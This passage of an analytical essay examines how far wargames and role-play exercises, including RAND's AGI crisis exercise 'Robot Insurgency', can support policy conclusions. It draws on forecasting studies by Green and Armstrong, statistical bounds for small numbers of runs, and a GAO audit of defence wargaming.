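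Green's game theorists spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict on average, and those who spent longer were hardly more accurate, which counts against the objection that they had little time. The objection that they had little information applies equally to the other two groups, who had the same information. Only 21 of the 558 people Green approached returned a forecast, though those who did were presumably willing to try. Green also added three conflicts of the types that game theorists prefer, to address the objection that his choice of conflicts did not suit them. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) reports results for eight conflicts, five of them from the earlier study. Game theorists were right 31 per cent of the time, unaided students 32 per cent and role-players 62 per cent.

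J. Scott Armstrong, an American forecasting researcher, argued in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* that the design of Green's first study had, if anything, favoured the game theorists. He also wrote that forecasting research seldom finds such large gains in accuracy. But Armstrong was not neutral, because Green took the role-play results for four of the six conflicts from Armstrong's earlier work.

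The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because Green's tests treat every forecast as a separate piece of evidence. Anything peculiar to one conflict affects every forecast about it, and 83 of the 158 role-play forecasts concerned the drug company. If each conflict counts once, role-play beat the game theorists in five out of six. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable to role-play would occur about 11 per cent of the time. Role-play beat unaided judgement in all six conflicts, which would happen by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The evidence that role-play is better than unaided judgement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is better than game theory.

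None of this shows that players can predict what governments would do about AGI. Green's players had familiar aims, such as higher pay or lower costs, and a list of options that always included the right answer. In an AGI crisis, the participants may not know what they want, and they may make a decision that no game designer thought of.

RAND's format also lacks players on opposing sides, which seem to have made Green's role-plays accurate. According to Armstrong, role-play predicts best when two parties in conflict respond to a large change. An AGI crisis is a large change, but the players in Robot Insurgency all sit on one side's committee. When they discuss how Beijing would react, they are only thinking about another party's role. Green tested this kind of thinking in *Role Thinking* by asking 27 naval postgraduate students to consider how each party to a conflict would see the situation.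 About a third of their 101 forecasts about nine conflicts were right, little better than guessing. Adding a second committee to play the Chinese government would probably improve RAND's evidence more than finding better-qualified players for the American one.

Organisations may ignore even an accurate role-play. Green describes Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company whose executives played the managers of rival generators before the government reorganised the market. The players behaved so differently from how the executives believed managers would and should behave that the company ignored the result. One of its managers later said that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

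### How far a facilitator can steer

Green briefed his role-players and then largely left them alone, so his results are weak evidence about sessions led by a facilitator. Parson writes that designers can bias an exercise in several ways, including by choosing the participants, giving unintended hints, and deciding what is relevant. Some of the bias has been deliberate. Parson cites a report that Japanese officers rigged naval wargames before the Battle of Midway in 1942 to mislead their superiors into approving the attack. He also describes an American air force game whose director concluded that the United States could win concessions from the Soviet Union by using nuclear weapons selectively, without starting a general nuclear war.

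The AGI exercises show no sign of anything like this, but a facilitator can influence players without intending to. In Robot Insurgency, the person who plays the National Security Advisor decides which topic the committee discusses next and when to move on. Smith and colleagues also adjusted the scenario and the proposed courses of action between runs to "help sharpen the discussion". This is a sensible way to improve an exercise, but if the designers sharpened the parts that earlier groups had found interesting, later groups were more likely to find them interesting too.

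Defenders can reply that players are free to object. In the passages of his chapter that the blog post quotes, Parson gives participants equal standing with the designers, including the right to criticise the game itself. He considers a critical debriefing essential because it lets players test the game's lessons against their own experience. This safeguard works best on subjects the players know well. A former deputy secretary will notice if the committee has powers it would not have in reality, but may accept whatever the expert briefer tells her about how AI agents spread.

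RAND could measure a facilitator's influence by randomly assigning groups to different facilitators running the same scenario. It could also publish the facilitator's prompts without revealing anything about the players. Readers could then see whether the players brought up a back channel to Beijing themselves or were answering a question about China.

### Four runs that end alike

When four groups reach the same conclusion, it is tempting to assume that nearly any group would. Suppose that a share p of all possible groups would reach it. The chance that n independent runs all do so is pⁿ. The lowest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that would produce it only 5 per cent of the time:

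pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this value a one-sided 95 per cent lower bound.

| Runs, all ending alike | Lower bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |

Four matching runs are therefore compatible with a true rate of slightly under half. If only three of the four had matched, the lower bound would fall to about 25 per cent. Robot Insurgency had 50 players, but the calculation has to use the number of runs because people in the same room persuade one another.

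The bound also assumes that the runs are independent, and RAND's were not fully independent because all four groups heard the same two news updates and started from similar courses of action. If something in the script determined the outcome, the four runs count as one observation and the bound is 5 per cent.

The other assumption is that the players are representative of the people whose behaviour the committee wants to know about. RAND's players were not, because its invitation list favoured people with an interest in AI. Suppose that 90 per cent of groups from such a list would ask for a tracing tool, but only 30 per cent of groups drawn at random from senior officials would. There would be a 66 per cent chance that four groups from the list all asked for it. Holding more sessions would only bring the estimate closer to 90 per cent, just as running a biased language model more times does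 not remove its bias.

An organiser could answer that no government is a random sample either. One particular committee will handle the next crisis, and its members will have got their jobs through politics. On this view, the best players are the people who hold those offices now, and one run with them is more useful than many with a cross-section of officials. That may be right, but these people are the hardest to recruit and may leave office at the next election.

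### Invitation lists and sponsors

Organisers who want to influence policy have a further reason not to invite a cross-section. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Enabling Change* (2022) reports on a paper in which Claude Garcia and his co-authors ask why strategy games have not improved environmental decisions, although players learn from them. They answer that powerful people have to play, because "students will not change laws". Green's students could predict decisions but had no power to make them. If an organiser invites legislators who already take AI seriously, the session may well lead to a law, but the participants' views are poor evidence of what legislators in general think.

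Sponsors influence the evidence mainly by choosing which exercises to pay for and which results to use. In the American defence department, a sponsor asks for a wargame, generally pays for it and receives the report. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, notes that the sponsor can then use the results "at its discretion", which makes selective quotation easy. Suppose that a navy wants a new underwater drone and commissions five games, and that the drone is useless but has a 30 per cent chance of looking good in any one game. The chance that it looks good in at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. A legislator who hears only about that game cannot know how the other four went.

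A public list of planned games would let readers see which games never produced a report and ask what happened to them. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for the same reason. For secret games, the list could go to a legislative committee with the necessary clearance.

### What the auditors found

The US defence department did not have even an internal list of its wargames when GAO examined them. For *Defense Analysis* (2023), GAO studied records from fiscal years 2017 to 2021, watched games and interviewed officials. No single office oversaw all the department's wargames. The department stored data from past games in separate systems, and its organisations did not tell one another about games they were planning. It had never assessed the risks of relying on contractors and research centres to run games, and none of the five services had standard training or qualifications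 for the people who ran them.

The department agreed with all ten of GAO's recommendations. GAO now lists three as implemented, all about education and qualifications in the Navy, the Air Force and the Space Force. The seven still open include a common approach to sharing data and a master calendar of wargames, on which GAO had received no update by December 2025, more than two and a half years after its report. Analysts still cannot easily compare the results of different games.

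GAO examined how the US Department of Defense manages wargames, not whether their conclusions were correct. It identified 13 principles that defence organisations commonly use to ensure quality, but a game could follow all 13 and still mislead its sponsor. Checking a game's conclusions would mean comparing them with later wars, exercises or tests. That would be hard even for an analyst with clearance, because the data are scattered over several systems.

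The department has a good reason to keep a game secret when it reveals war plans, but less reason when an exercise uses an invented crisis and public information, as Robot Insurgency does. RAND publishes its reports on such exercises and had this one reviewed, but the two reviewers were the authors' colleagues, and readers have no transcript to compare with the report. RAND could remove the players' names from the notes and give them to a second team, which would list the key issues without seeing the first team's list. Agreement between the two lists would be better evidence that the report is faithful to the exercise than another review of the finished text.

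People who design wargames often accept that games alone cannot support a policy. Becca Wasser, who headed the gaming laboratory at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, advised the Pentagon to be cautious about using wargames alone to argue for a weapon or a plan, and to pair their results with additional research (Gordon, 2023, *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*). Appleget, Kline and Burks, writing for the Center for International Maritime Security, want the Pentagon to treat wargames as one stage in a cycle that also includes computer simulations and other analysis. For example, players might suggest cutting off infected data centres, and engineers would then calculate how much of the power grid would fail as a result.

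### Four conclusions that need different support

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the committee wants to conclude. One run may be enough to show that something is possible, especially if someone can check the point outside the game. Parson repeats an example from Thomas Schelling, who took part in early crisis games. In a game about a Soviet invasion of northern Iran, a military planner realised that Tehran had ten times as much jet fuel as people had thought, because households cooked with kerosene, which aircraft could also burn. Anyone could confirm this by checking the city's kerosene supplies, so it did not matter how many groups had noticed the fuel or how likely the invasion was.

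The absence of an idea from an exercise proves much less. Only one of the four Robot Insurgency groups pointed out that the rogue agents would probably also control the telephone networks. If a quarter of all groups would think of this, the chance that four groups would all miss it is 0.75⁴, or 32 per cent, so RAND could easily have finished its series without hearing the point.

A single run can also reveal a gap in a plan. In 1990 British health officials simulated a reform under which new purchasing bodies would buy care from hospitals. Under budget pressure, the purchasers pushed hospitals to lower the quality of care, which showed that the two sides would have to agree on measures of quality beforehand. However, officials have to check an apparent gap against the actual plans. A junior analyst playing the secretary of state may ask for a back channel to Beijing without knowing whether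 a secret one already exists. Officials can find out in an afternoon, and should do so before paying for a new one.

Claims about likelihood need much more. The probability that an AI crisis leads to, say, a war with China is the product of three others:

P(crisis) × P(mobilisation, given the crisis) × P(war, given mobilisation)

If these three probabilities are 5, 60 and 50 per cent, their product is 1.5 per cent. An exercise like Robot Insurgency can provide evidence only about the second, and four runs leave even that figure very uncertain. The first has to come from forecasters or other research. The third depends partly on how Beijing would respond, which a game with a second team might help to estimate. An official who cites a war in a game as a forecast is treating the first and third probabilities as 100 per cent.

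Showing that a policy works is harder still, because it requires a comparison. RAND intends to give some future players a tool for the rapid attribution that earlier players asked for. Suppose that 30 per cent of groups choose a response that suits the real attacker without the tool, and 60 per cent do with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, RAND would need about 42 runs with the tool and 42 without. At 10 to 16 players per run, that is roughly a thousand people. RAND had held 52 sessions across nine scenarios by October 2025. It would also have to assume that the tool works as described, so the runs could show that accurate attribution improves decisions but not that engineers can build the tool.

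The committee's request to Congress combines two of these conclusions, that the government has no quick way to trace AI-enabled attacks and that a tool would help it respond. Robot Insurgency supports the first if the intelligence agencies confirm it. The committee would have to rely on the players' opinion for the second.

### If exercises only train people

Defenders of exercises can argue that rehearsal prepares people for a crisis even if it predicts nothing. People who have rehearsed a crisis know whom to call and what they are allowed to do, and they have already discovered that some plans are missing. They may respond better even to a crisis that looks nothing like the scenario. This defence does not require representative players or a likely scenario, so most of the problems described so far do not apply to it.

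The claim that an exercise teaches its players needs evidence that they later perform better than similar people who have not played. The usual evidence is weaker, such as players' reports that they learned something, or organisers' observations that players' views changed. GAO's audit doesn't help, because the auditors left out games held mainly for teaching. The defence department credits wargames with key contributions to its planning for the Pacific in the Second World War. That may be correct, but the Japanese navy played wargames too, and the war cannot show how the American navy would have fought without them.

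Parson's doubts apply most strongly to what players learn about the subject itself. He points out that teaching by game assumes that the designers' insights are true, important and fairly lasting, and that decision-makers would act differently if they understood them. The designer of an AGI exercise has no past cases to check it against, as the designer of a flood exercise does, so players may learn the wrong lesson thoroughly. For example, an official who has played two exercises in which rogue agents take over factories may look for the same pattern in a crisis that begins with a subtle change in the bond market.

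The training claim is more convincing for skills that do not depend on how AI develops. Officials who have practised passing a warning from a company to a minister can use that experience whether the cause is a rogue AI agent or a cybercriminal. Organisers can also observe this skill directly by watching who fails to pass the warning on. The gaps that exercises expose are real even if AGI never arrives, but someone has to close them. The defence department, for example, accepted all of GAO's recommendations but has left seven open.

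A government could test the training claim by randomly assigning half of a set of teams of officials to a two-hour exercise and the other half to two hours of reading and discussing an after-action report. Six months later, all the teams would face an unannounced drill, and assessors who did not know which teams had played would record how quickly each one warned the right people. Reading is the right comparison because it is cheaper and needs no facilitator. The drill should use a different crisis from the exercise, so that teams could not do well merely by having memorised the first one.
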